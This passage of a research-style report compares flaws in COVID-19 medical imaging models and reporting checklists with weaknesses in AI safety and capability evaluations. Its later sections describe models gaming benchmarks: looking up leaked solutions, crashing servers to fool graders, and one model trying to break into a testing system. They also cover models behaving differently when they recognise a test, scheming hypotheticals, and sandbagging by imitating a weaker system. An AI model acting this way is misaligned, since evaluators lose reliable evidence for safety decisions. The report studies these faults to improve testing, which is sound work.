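| SPIRIT-AI | 2020 | The plan for a clinical trial | The system, the workflow, and the handling of inputs and outputs |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | The report of a clinical trial | How people worked with the system, the skills they needed, and its errors |

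TRIPOD+AI replaces the 2015 checklist and applies to both regression and machine learning. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) report in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that they chose its contents through two rounds of surveys, the second with 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting. They had announced the project in April 2019, before the pandemic, and finished it five years later. The pandemic had more influence on PROBAST+AI. In October 2020, Moons and colleagues surveyed more than 50 of the researchers who had applied the old PROBAST to COVID-19 models, and used their answers to draft the first list of new questions.

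The last three standards in the table cover testing a model in clinical practice. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes DECIDE-AI as a guideline for small live studies that come before larger ones. SPIRIT-AI covers how to write the plan for a trial, and CONSORT-AI covers how to report the results. In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) built CONSORT-AI as an extension of the existing rules for randomised trials.

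REFORMS came from a group that included Kapoor and Narayanan. In their earlier paper on leakage, the two had suggested that it was common partly because existing checklists did not address it, and that most of those checklists served only one research community.

### Two items applied to the COVID-19 models

In some CT studies, the way researchers split their data may have left slices of the same lung on both sides of the split. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) presents the updated CLAIM, which has an item for this. As listed in *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*, item 20 covers the level at which the parts of the data are disjoint. A team that had shuffled slices would have to write "slice" where a careful team would write "patient", and any reviewer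 who knew the problem would see the fault.

PROBAST+AI goes further. Assessors judge whether there was evidence that the researchers avoided leakage when they split the data, so a paper that does not mention leakage cannot get a clear yes. Neither item would have helped a team that tested its model on a merged collection without knowing that it contained the model's training images, because the team would have reported in good faith that the two datasets were separate.

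The 2015 TRIPOD only required researchers to explain how they arrived at their sample size, so "we used all available patients" was an acceptable answer. Item 10 of TRIPOD+AI also requires them to justify that the sample was large enough, separately for developing the model and for testing it.

Formulas for this existed before the pandemic. One, by Riley and colleagues, gives the number of patients *n* needed to keep the expected exaggeration of the predictors' effects through overfitting to about 10%:

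n = p / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

Here *p* is the number of predictors the team considers, including those it later drops, and *S* is 0.9. R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the team expects the model to explain. If the outcome is as common as it was in the median COVID-19 study, a cautious R² would be about 0.09, and the formula requires 95 patients for each predictor. The median model had 414 patients, enough for four predictors. If the team expected an R² of 0.18, it would need 45 patients per predictor and could consider nine. Researchers often had dozens of measurements to choose from, so most teams that did this calculation would have had to discard many of them in advance or find more patients.

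The same item would have exposed the weak validations. A reasonably precise estimate of the C index requires about 100 patients with the outcome, and the median validation had fewer than half that many.

### A bad study can be well reported

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting standard, so it covers what researchers disclose. Collins and colleagues write that it does not prescribe how to build or test a model and "is not a quality appraisal tool". They refer readers to PROBAST for judging the quality of what researchers did.

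A team can satisfy the TRIPOD+AI item on missing data, which requires a description and a reason, by reporting that it dropped every patient with an incomplete record because its software could not handle gaps. The corresponding PROBAST+AI question is whether the team handled those patients appropriately, and it did not. Some TRIPOD+AI items can be met by admitting an omission. For example, a team with no protocol meets the item on protocols by stating that it did not prepare one.

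*Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of AI for detecting inflammation around dental implants, found that the studies it covered met between 67.5% and 82.5% of the CLAIM items, with a mean of 73.3%. The mean alone is misleading because it obscures serious gaps. The studies consistently reported their objectives, network designs and funding, but none had an external validation, a registration or an accessible protocol, and only one justified its sample size.

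Quality standards depend on reporting, because a reviewer cannot judge a step that the paper leaves out. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, kept to the old PROBAST for this reason. Many of the studies did not mention calibration or safeguards against leakage, so the reviewers expected a full assessment with the new tool to mostly measure gaps in reporting.

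### Adherence since the pandemic

It is too early to know whether the new standards work. Most of the studies in recent reviews date from before TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025), which provides a system for scoring how well papers follow TRIPOD+AI, did not appear online until December 2025. A fair test would compare similar papers from before and after the standards were published, or journals that enforce a checklist with journals that do not.

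The limited evidence gives little reason for optimism. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports a 2025 review of 216 studies in which language models summarised medical texts. In 211 of them, the researchers did not refer to any reporting standard. The reviewers rated 192, or 89%, at high risk of bias, mainly because the papers gave too little detail on the prompts, the model version and how the researchers judged the output. That is very close to the 90% for COVID-19 prognostic models and the 87% for machine-learning models from before the pandemic. The similarity may be partly coincidental, since PROBAST was designed for prediction models and fits text summaries poorly, but most researchers who took up the new technology were again working without a standard.

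The figures for imaging are more hopeful. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* scored 138 papers on brain tumours from 2018 to 2021 and found that they met an average of 20 of the 42 items in the first CLAIM, or 48%. The dental studies averaged 73%. Reporting may have improved in between, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two reviews cover different diseases and scans, and different reviewers judged what met each item.

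Researchers also still cite old results. *Deep Learning Network Selection and Optimized Information Fusion for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection*, by Caliman Sturdza, Filip and colleagues (2025), compares network designs for reading chest images. Its evidence for one design includes the 98% accuracy from Narin and colleagues' study, whose healthy images came from small children. The 2025 paper does warn that very high scores tend to come from small, uniform test sets.

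### The mpox images

The response to the international spread of mpox, then called monkeypox, in 2022 suggests that researchers had not absorbed the lesson. In June, Ahsan and colleagues posted a collection of skin images for training diagnostic models, and wrote that Cohen's collection of COVID-19 X-rays had inspired them. Cohen had already added a note to that collection asking people not to claim diagnostic performance without a clinical study.

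In *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images*, Vega, Schneider and Satagopam (2023) traced where the new images came from. Ahsan and colleagues had found them through Google, and some belonged to stock-photo agencies such as Getty Images and Shutterstock. Of these images, 43 were labelled as mpox, 47 as chickenpox, 17 as measles and 54 as normal skin. Ahsan and colleagues mentioned in their preprint that doctors had analysed the collection procedure, but they did not explain how, or establish that the patient in any given picture had the disease on the label.

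Ahsan and colleagues reported an accuracy of 97% for telling mpox from chickenpox and 88% for telling mpox from everything else. Using the method that Maguolo and Nanni had applied to the X-rays, Vega and colleagues covered the rash in each picture with rectangles and trained the same type of network on what remained. It scored 94% on the first task and 91% on the second. Answering "not mpox" every time would be right for about 73% of the whole collection, so the network had clearly learned something, but almost certainly not the look of the rash. The position and size of the rectangles still revealed where the rash was and how far it extended, which weakens the experiment. Even so, a model that does about as well without seeing the skin lesions is not evidence that a computer can diagnose them.

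The preprint might have done little harm if other researchers had ignored it. Vega and colleagues list eight later papers that refer to it, six of them peer-reviewed. For one paper, in the *Journal of Medical Systems*, researchers trained their own models on the images, described the images as verified by experts, and suggested that health workers could use the method for mass screening. Vega and colleagues wrote to the makers of the image collection and learned that these were graduate students who had done the work as part of their training. Vega and colleagues lay much of the blame on the supervisors, reviewers and editors who let the work pass.

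None of this counts against TRIPOD+AI or PROBAST+AI, which did not exist yet. But TRIPOD, PROBAST and the first CLAIM already offered good guidance, and the Cambridge review of COVID-19 imaging models had already been published. The failure it described was well known, yet researchers repeated it two years later.

### A fault the checklists can miss

A model can also pass the usual checks and still be of little use. When nurses or doctors suspect that a patient is getting worse, they order tests, call a specialist and take measurements more often. These actions enter the hospital's records, and a model that uses them can predict deterioration well, largely because staff have already noticed it.

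This is closer to a shortcut, like the X-ray view that reveals a patient was too ill to stand, than to data leakage, because the orders are in the record when the model makes its prediction. The effect can be strong. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study of about 42.9 million hospital stays. Models in that study that had only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published performance of models using full records.

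The Epic Sepsis Model is meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version, but an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays found 0.63. In another study, the AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. Leaving out those predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the doctors' actions may not explain the whole difference.

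An updated version of the model did far better. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 in the ordinary test and from 0.80 to 0.90 when researchers used only predictions made before the first relevant order, such as one for antibiotics or a blood culture. The fault is therefore avoidable, but a hospital would have needed the second test to tell the two versions apart on this point.

Yang and colleagues argue that leakage checks and external validation do not reveal whether a model relies on doctors' suspicions, since doctors at a second hospital also order tests when they are worried. They want developers to specify when the model is supposed to help and to measure its performance using only the information available by then. PROBAST+AI already includes a question on whether the predictors were available at the time of intended use. That question would expose the problem if the researchers had defined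 the time as "before anyone suspects sepsis", but not if they had written "during the hospital stay". Yang and colleagues' proposal is untested, as their article is a viewpoint with no original data.

### Who makes researchers comply?

Moons and colleagues list twelve groups that could use PROBAST+AI. Funders could require its criteria in grant applications, editors could require completed assessments, regulators could apply it to software sold as a medical device, and hospital staff could consult it before buying a model. These are suggestions, and the article describes the use of prediction models in healthcare as largely unregulated.

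Journals have the simplest means of enforcement, because they can refuse a paper. *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)* reports that all JMIR Publications journals have officially adopted its checklist, which merges several earlier ones. The article points to seven of the publisher's papers as good examples, but these don't show how many weak papers the editors turned away. Checking papers properly also takes time. For *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, ChatGPT found the relevant passages and drafted PROBAST+AI ratings, and the reviewers then checked every rating themselves. Journals might save some labour by doing the same.

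Journals see a study only when it is finished, and they have no power over preprints or over models that companies sell without publishing anything. Funders could act earlier, while a team can still recruit more patients or find a second hospital. Hospitals are the last to encounter a model, but they have the strongest reason to care whether it works, and they can test it on their own patients regardless of what its makers have published.

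Sceptics can fairly object that more checklists will mostly produce more box-ticking. A researcher can fill in 27 items on the day of submission, when it is too late to change the study. If editors look at the total number of items met, a statement about funding counts for as much as an external validation, and researchers will meet the easiest items first. The dental studies fit this pattern, although nobody has shown that their authors were aiming for a score.

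A checklist does at least make gaps easy to find. The dental reviewers could report that no study had external validation because CLAIM required them to check each one for it. Collins and colleagues recommend using TRIPOD+AI early in the writing, but the data have usually been collected by then, and the sample-size item would be more useful before the study begins. The objection therefore applies mainly to adding up items into a score. Roberts and colleagues avoided this by making eight CLAIM items compulsory for deep-learning papers. An editor or a hospital could set a similar minimum, such as no overlap between training and test patients, a justified sample size and a test on outside data, and reject anything that falls short.

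## How far does the comparison with AI safety evaluation hold?

A hospital that relied on a COVID-19 model and a company that relies on a dangerous-capability evaluation both use a score on a limited set of cases to draw a conclusion about cases outside it. The hospital generalized from a few hundred past patients to those who would arrive the next week, and the company generalizes from 40 hacking exercises, or a few hundred questions about viruses, to what people could do with its system after release.

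A conclusion drawn from a test score fails if the test sample does not resemble the real-world cases it stands for. Young children's X-rays were a poor stand-in for those of uninfected adults on a hospital ward, and written virology questions may be a poor stand-in for laboratory work. The conclusion also fails if something other than the ability being tested produced the score. A network could base its prediction on the side marker on an X-ray, and a language model can reproduce an answer from its training data. In both fields, the score alone does not reveal these problems, so someone has to examine how the researchers built the test.

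However, driving tests and opinion polls have the same weaknesses, so which lessons carry over from medicine to AI safety evaluation depends on how the two fields differ.

### Outcomes that nobody wants to observe

Researchers could compare a COVID-19 model's predictions with outcomes within about a month, because most patients had recovered or died by then, although most validations included too few outcomes. AI safety evaluators have no such outcomes for a biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people, so they cannot calculate a C index or check calibration. They have to use proxy tasks, and they cannot wait for a real attack to find out how good those proxies were.

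Outcomes do exist for common and less serious faults. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased OpenAI model write a new one. They used the rates of 20 faults in the new answers, such as deceiving the user, as forecasts and compared them with the rates in use after release. When a fault's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every fault would stay as common as before. That assumption was the benchmark here, as age was in the London study of COVID-19 models. One form of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 answers instead of 1.7.

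OpenAI could discover that miss because it could count the cases. Rare harms are harder to count. If a harm never occurs in *n* conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval). Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, so a harm absent from all of them could still occur as often as once in 430,000, or about 2,300 times in a billion conversations. They accept that deliberately difficult tests remain crucial for rare risks, but nobody can compare the results of those tests with outcomes.

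### A system that may recognise the test

The 4C Mortality Score gives a patient the same number of points in a study as on a ward, but the text a language model receives in a test may reveal that it is a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models the records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones and asked which were which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. Because Li and colleagues asked directly, these figures measure how well the models can recognise a test when prompted, not how often they notice one unprompted.

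A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. This is weaker evidence, because the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways.

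OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. A model's guess about what the evaluators want may therefore matter more than whether it recognises a test.

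Developers do not always publish enough to tell which pattern applies. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a reading of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of the test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

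*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model that schemes, or covertly works against its instructions, less often when it recognises a test. The model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the safety limit is 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of real cases, and the company has passed it when it should have failed. Repeating the test would only give a more precise estimate of the 5% rate.

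This weakens one of the main remedies from medicine, which is to test a model on data from somewhere else. Images from another hospital exposed many of the shortcuts in the X-ray models, but an AI system may recognise a second organisation's evaluation as well as the first. It helps more to make the test resemble ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute built scenarios that none of the models it tested could reliably distinguish from real use, so such tests are possible, at least for some tasks and for the models of early 2026.

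### Which way the errors run

Leakage raised the scores of COVID-19 models, which made them look more useful than they were. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a higher score means a more dangerous system, so leakage would make a system look more dangerous than it is. Tests of safeguards, such as those that measure how often a system refuses harmful requests, are closer to the medical case, because leakage would make a system look safer than it is.

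| What is tested | Fault | Score | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 model | Leakage or a shortcut | Too high | The model is useful to doctors |
| Dangerous capability | Contamination | Too high | The system is more dangerous than it is |
| Dangerous capability | Weak elicitation | Too low | The system is safer than it is |
| Safeguards | Training on the test's own requests, or better behaviour during tests | Too high | The safeguards work |

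Contamination can make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. Similarly, a system that has learned to refuse certain wordings could refuse every request in a safeguard test but comply when a user rephrases them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around safety training.

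The faults also differ in how likely anyone is to catch them. A researcher in 2020 hoped for a high score and had little reason to look for the mistake behind it. A company about to release a product hopes for a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. It will check an alarming result carefully and may well find the contamination, but it has less reason to recheck a reassuring one. Weak elicitation, which lowers the score, is therefore the closer counterpart of leakage in the COVID-19 models in terms of incentives. The errors that survive probably lean towards understating danger, though this is an inference and nobody has measured it.

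Underestimating a danger is usually also worse than overestimating it. A company that overestimates a danger delays a release or adds unnecessary safeguards, and users go without a useful product for a while. It can reverse these decisions when better evidence arrives. If it underestimates the danger, the harm may be permanent and may fall on people who never used the product.

The trade-off has the same form as net benefit in medicine. A company that considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a needless precaution should take the precaution whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Suppose its staff think there is a 20% chance that a new system has a dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability in 80% of the systems that have it and never gives a false alarm. Of 1,000 such systems, 200 would have the ability, and 40 of those would pass the test along with all 800 harmless systems.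 The chance of danger after a clean result is therefore 40 in 840, or nearly 5%. To bring it below 1%, the test would have to detect the ability about 96% of the time.

The ratio of 99 to 1 is only an assumption, and precautions can be expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. But a false alarm about one release is easier to undo than a badly designed law.

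### What a clean result can establish

The calculation also assumed that the company knew how often its test would miss a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that real evaluations have no principled way to determine this. A COVID-19 formula gives every doctor the same answer, but an AI system can do more for a user with better prompts and tools, including tools that nobody had built at the time of the test. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, improved sharply when given better software. *Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore treats any claim about a model's abilities that omits details of the elicitation as a claim about one test set-up.

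A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart point out that many safety cases depend on two assumptions that developers should have to justify. The first is that a system cannot do harm with an ability it did not show in testing. The second is that weaker abilities, which serve as a warning, will appear before dangerous ones. The warning may come too late if the gap between the weaker and the dangerous abilities is shorter than the time between tests, and there may be no warning if they appear together.

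The first assumption is easier to defend for misuse than for systems acting on their own. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out the system's abilities. They probably can be when the attackers are amateurs, particularly if they can test a version without safety training or train the system further. They may have no advantage against a state, or after someone has stolen or published the model. Being better than human attackers would not be enough if a system pursued its own aims, because it might use abilities that no human had drawn out.

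*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that behavioural tests have a limit that more elicitation cannot remove. A system that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws could imitate a weaker system, much as a chess master can lose to a beginner through moves that the beginner takes for honest mistakes. A beginner cannot pretend to be a master. A sharper evaluator might catch an imperfect imitation, but no behavioural test can catch an exact one, so a company that argues from clean results alone has to assume that the system was cooperating. The proof does not show that any existing system hides its abilities, and it leaves open whether a system could work out the right imitation.

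Before release, a company may not be able to measure everything it would like to know. Evaluators can count the exercises a system solves, but its effect on the likelihood of a successful attack on a power grid also depends on the grid's defences, the attackers' skill and how fast others respond, all of which keep changing. Evaluators who try to include these factors must make many arbitrary choices, and each choice gives them another chance to arrive at the preferred answer.

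The evidence is thinnest on loss of control, the possibility that AI systems act against human oversight and people cannot stop them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this risk "nascent". There are no settled methods for measuring it. When a model does well on a benchmark of good behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra finds companies' claims about the risk too imprecise to verify or disprove, and wants much more public evidence before auditors start checking them. The COVID-19 reviewers were in a better position because they had an agreed list of questions in PROBAST and could name the fault in each study.

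### Are imperfect tests better than none?

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim accepts many of these criticisms but still defends testing. In his view, people can go wrong by trusting evaluations or by ignoring them, and policymakers who ignore them usually end up with no evidence. Even a bad evaluation gives some information to a reader who understands what it tested.

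He is right that a flawed test can still provide information. In the example above, a clean result from a test that missed one dangerous system in five still cut the chance of danger from 20% to under 5%. But the COVID-19 models show that a flawed tool has to be compared with what people would have used otherwise. A hospital without a model still had each patient's age and oxygen level, and a doctor who replaced those with the Wuhan blood-test rule would probably have made worse decisions. Likewise, a weak test does harm if a clean result leads a company to skip safeguards it would otherwise have added.

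Barnett and Thiergart also call evaluations valuable, and object only to making them the main assurance of safety. The disagreement is therefore about what a company should do after a clean or unclear result. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) criticizes reliance on access limits but concedes that they are a rational hedge when a developer cannot tell what others will get its model to do. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies took a similar approach in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Loss of control is harder to handle this way, because the harm could begin before release, while a company is still training the system or using it internally.

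## Where do leakage and shortcuts enter AI capability tests?

An AI system can pass a capability test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure, just as an X-ray model could score well without detecting COVID-19. The main faults in the COVID-19 studies have rough counterparts in AI testing.

| COVID-19 models | AI capability tests |
|---|---|
| Test images were also in the training data | Test tasks or their solutions are in the training data |
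| The model used blood results from after the decision | The system finds the answer during the test |
| The labels did not reliably show who had the disease | The scoring program accepts wrong solutions |
| Scanner marks or body size gave the answer away | The system can solve the task without the skill |

The third row is the loosest match, because an AI system with software tools can sometimes interfere with the program that scores it, whereas an X-ray model could not change a patient's laboratory result.

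### Solutions in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, that tests how well AI systems repair software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem that programmers have already fixed in one of 12 public projects. The AI system gets a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and its solution has to pass tests that it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after experts had checked 1,699 candidate problems, and it became standard for developers to report their scores on it when they released new models. OpenAI also tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework.

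In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its tasks come from public projects, so the original repairs can end up in training data. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the solutions while asking, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much.

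GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required adding a setting with a particular name, which the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from a later version of the software. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

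Other faults in the benchmark made scores too low. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Some tests required one particular way of writing the code and so rejected other correct repairs, and others checked for functions that the task description had not mentioned. If all of these faulty tasks are impossible to solve honestly, a perfect programmer who had not seen the solutions would score at most 84%. The benchmark could therefore overstate one system's ability and understate another's, depending on what was in each one's training data.

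*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that scores on biology tests can also be too high when the questions resemble training data. A model that has memorised the answer to a virology question still knows that answer and could give it to a user, but its score is not evidence of how it would do on questions it has not seen.

### Answers found during the test

Keeping a test out of the training data does not help if the system can look up the answers. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched for such cases in its old transcripts, which record what a system wrote and did during a test. Hamin and Edelman describe the search in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They count it as cheating if a model solves a task in a way that makes the measurement invalid, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule.

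The exercises in Cybench come from past hacking competitions, and many competitors have published their solutions online. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved an exercise by finding one of these solutions, and one case in which o3 did. In another case, models found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice downloaded a later version of the software and read how its programmers had fixed the problem. This closely resembles the COVID-19 models that used blood tests from a patient's last days, because both used information that would not yet exist when the model was needed.

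Successful searches made up only 0.3% of the Cybench transcripts, which is a lower bound. The figure may be too low for newer systems, because the only two models that succeeded were among the most capable that CAISI had examined. The effect can be much larger on other tests. CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment by the company Scale AI, in which models' performance fell by about 15% when they could no longer reach a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

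Evaluators cannot disconnect a system from the internet during a test of web research such as BrowseComp, on which Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted some of the answers. In a correction to its report on that model, Anthropic stated that an improved check had flagged 11 answers that the model reached in an unintended way while working as a team of agents. The company blocked the sources of the leaks and ran those 11 questions again. The model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also flagged 11 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got only five right on the second attempt. A model that used a leaked answer may therefore still have been able to find it without the leak.

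### Graders that accept wrong solutions

A program called a grader usually decides whether an AI agent has completed a task. In CVE-Bench, a test of cyber-offence, the agent must exploit a known flaw in software, and the grader checks the target server for a certain effect, such as a crash. CAISI found that several models crashed the server by overloading it, without using the flaw. Such false successes made up at least 4.8% of the transcripts from CAISI's own version of the test.

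A similar fault became apparent in CVE-Bench when an agent built on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at a difficult task. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) reports that repairing the grader for three such tasks lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%, and that a stricter check on another nine tasks lowered them by up to 32.5%. Anyone relying on the old scores would have overestimated how dangerous these agents were.

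Such faults are common. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, applied a checklist to ten agent benchmarks. In seven, the grading did not reliably show whether the agent had completed the task, and in seven, the task was open to shortcuts or could be impossible even for an agent with the right skill. On one benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any tasks. Another, τ-bench, includes customer requests that an agent should recognise as impossible, such as changing a non-refundable airline ticket. An agent that always returned an empty answer passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, but the researchers chose them partly for their popularity, so the faults affected scores that many people were using.

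Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. All 14 models in one of CAISI's analyses tried at least once to guess a Cybench solution, and none guessed correctly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later found that all five models it checked had tried to cheat on its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%, though AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* does not give the rates in its text. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model tried to get into AISI's own testing system from an outside service and set off a security alert. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and believes that no successful cheating has inflated them.

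A study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, cited in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), gives far higher figures. In between 27% and 78% of reported successes, the agent reached the correct result but broke the rules on how to get there. This definition is broader than CAISI's. It includes, for example, an agent that skips a required identity check and then books the right flight, even though that agent has shown it can book a flight.

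Frequent cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a task takes a person when the model can complete it half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

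| Attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

Counting every such attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but Anthropic's repeated questions show that this is not always true. Counting them as successes credits the model for work it did not do. Leaving them out removes cases that differ from the rest, as COVID-19 studies did when they excluded patients who were still in hospital. After these exclusions, METR had no data left for several of the longest and most informative tasks. It did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research,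 but it relied on other scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Questions that give away their answers

A multiple-choice test can contain shortcuts even if its answer key and grading are correct. WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 questions, is a common proxy for dangerous biological knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used it to check whether removing dangerous texts from the training data had kept that knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* also tested three other models on the answer options without the questions. All three chose the correct option on the same 405 questions, or 32% of the set. If they had guessed independently at random among the four options, all three would have been right on only about 20.

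This experiment resembles the one in which Maguolo and Nanni hid the lungs on chest X-rays and found that a network could still tell the image collections apart. The length of an option is one obvious clue. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP-Bio questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually correct. A model could therefore score well partly through test-taking skill. Memorisation might also explain some of the 405, because the questions are public and a model could recognise the options.

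But a question is not always bad just because a model can answer it correctly without seeing it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) points out that a model may infer the missing question and then answer it, which can take real knowledge. In an example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. To separate the two cases, *BenchMarker* has models answer from the options and then guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guess is wrong. *Deep Ignorance* removed all 405 questions without making this distinction, so the 868 that remain are a cautious selection, and some of the discarded ones may have been sound.

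### What does a benchmark measure?

Even without leaks or shortcuts, a test may lack construct validity, meaning that it measures something other than the danger in question. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The model, Beam, took only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that do not need images. On a second test, with 100 questions about dangerous pathogens, Beam scored highest, but the top five models were within one percentage point, or one question, of each other. The standard error on 100 questions is four to five points for scores between 20% and 80%, so the test could not establish which of the five knew most.

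Psychologists have long been concerned with construct validity because they cannot observe traits such as intelligence directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that presented a new or substantially changed benchmark.

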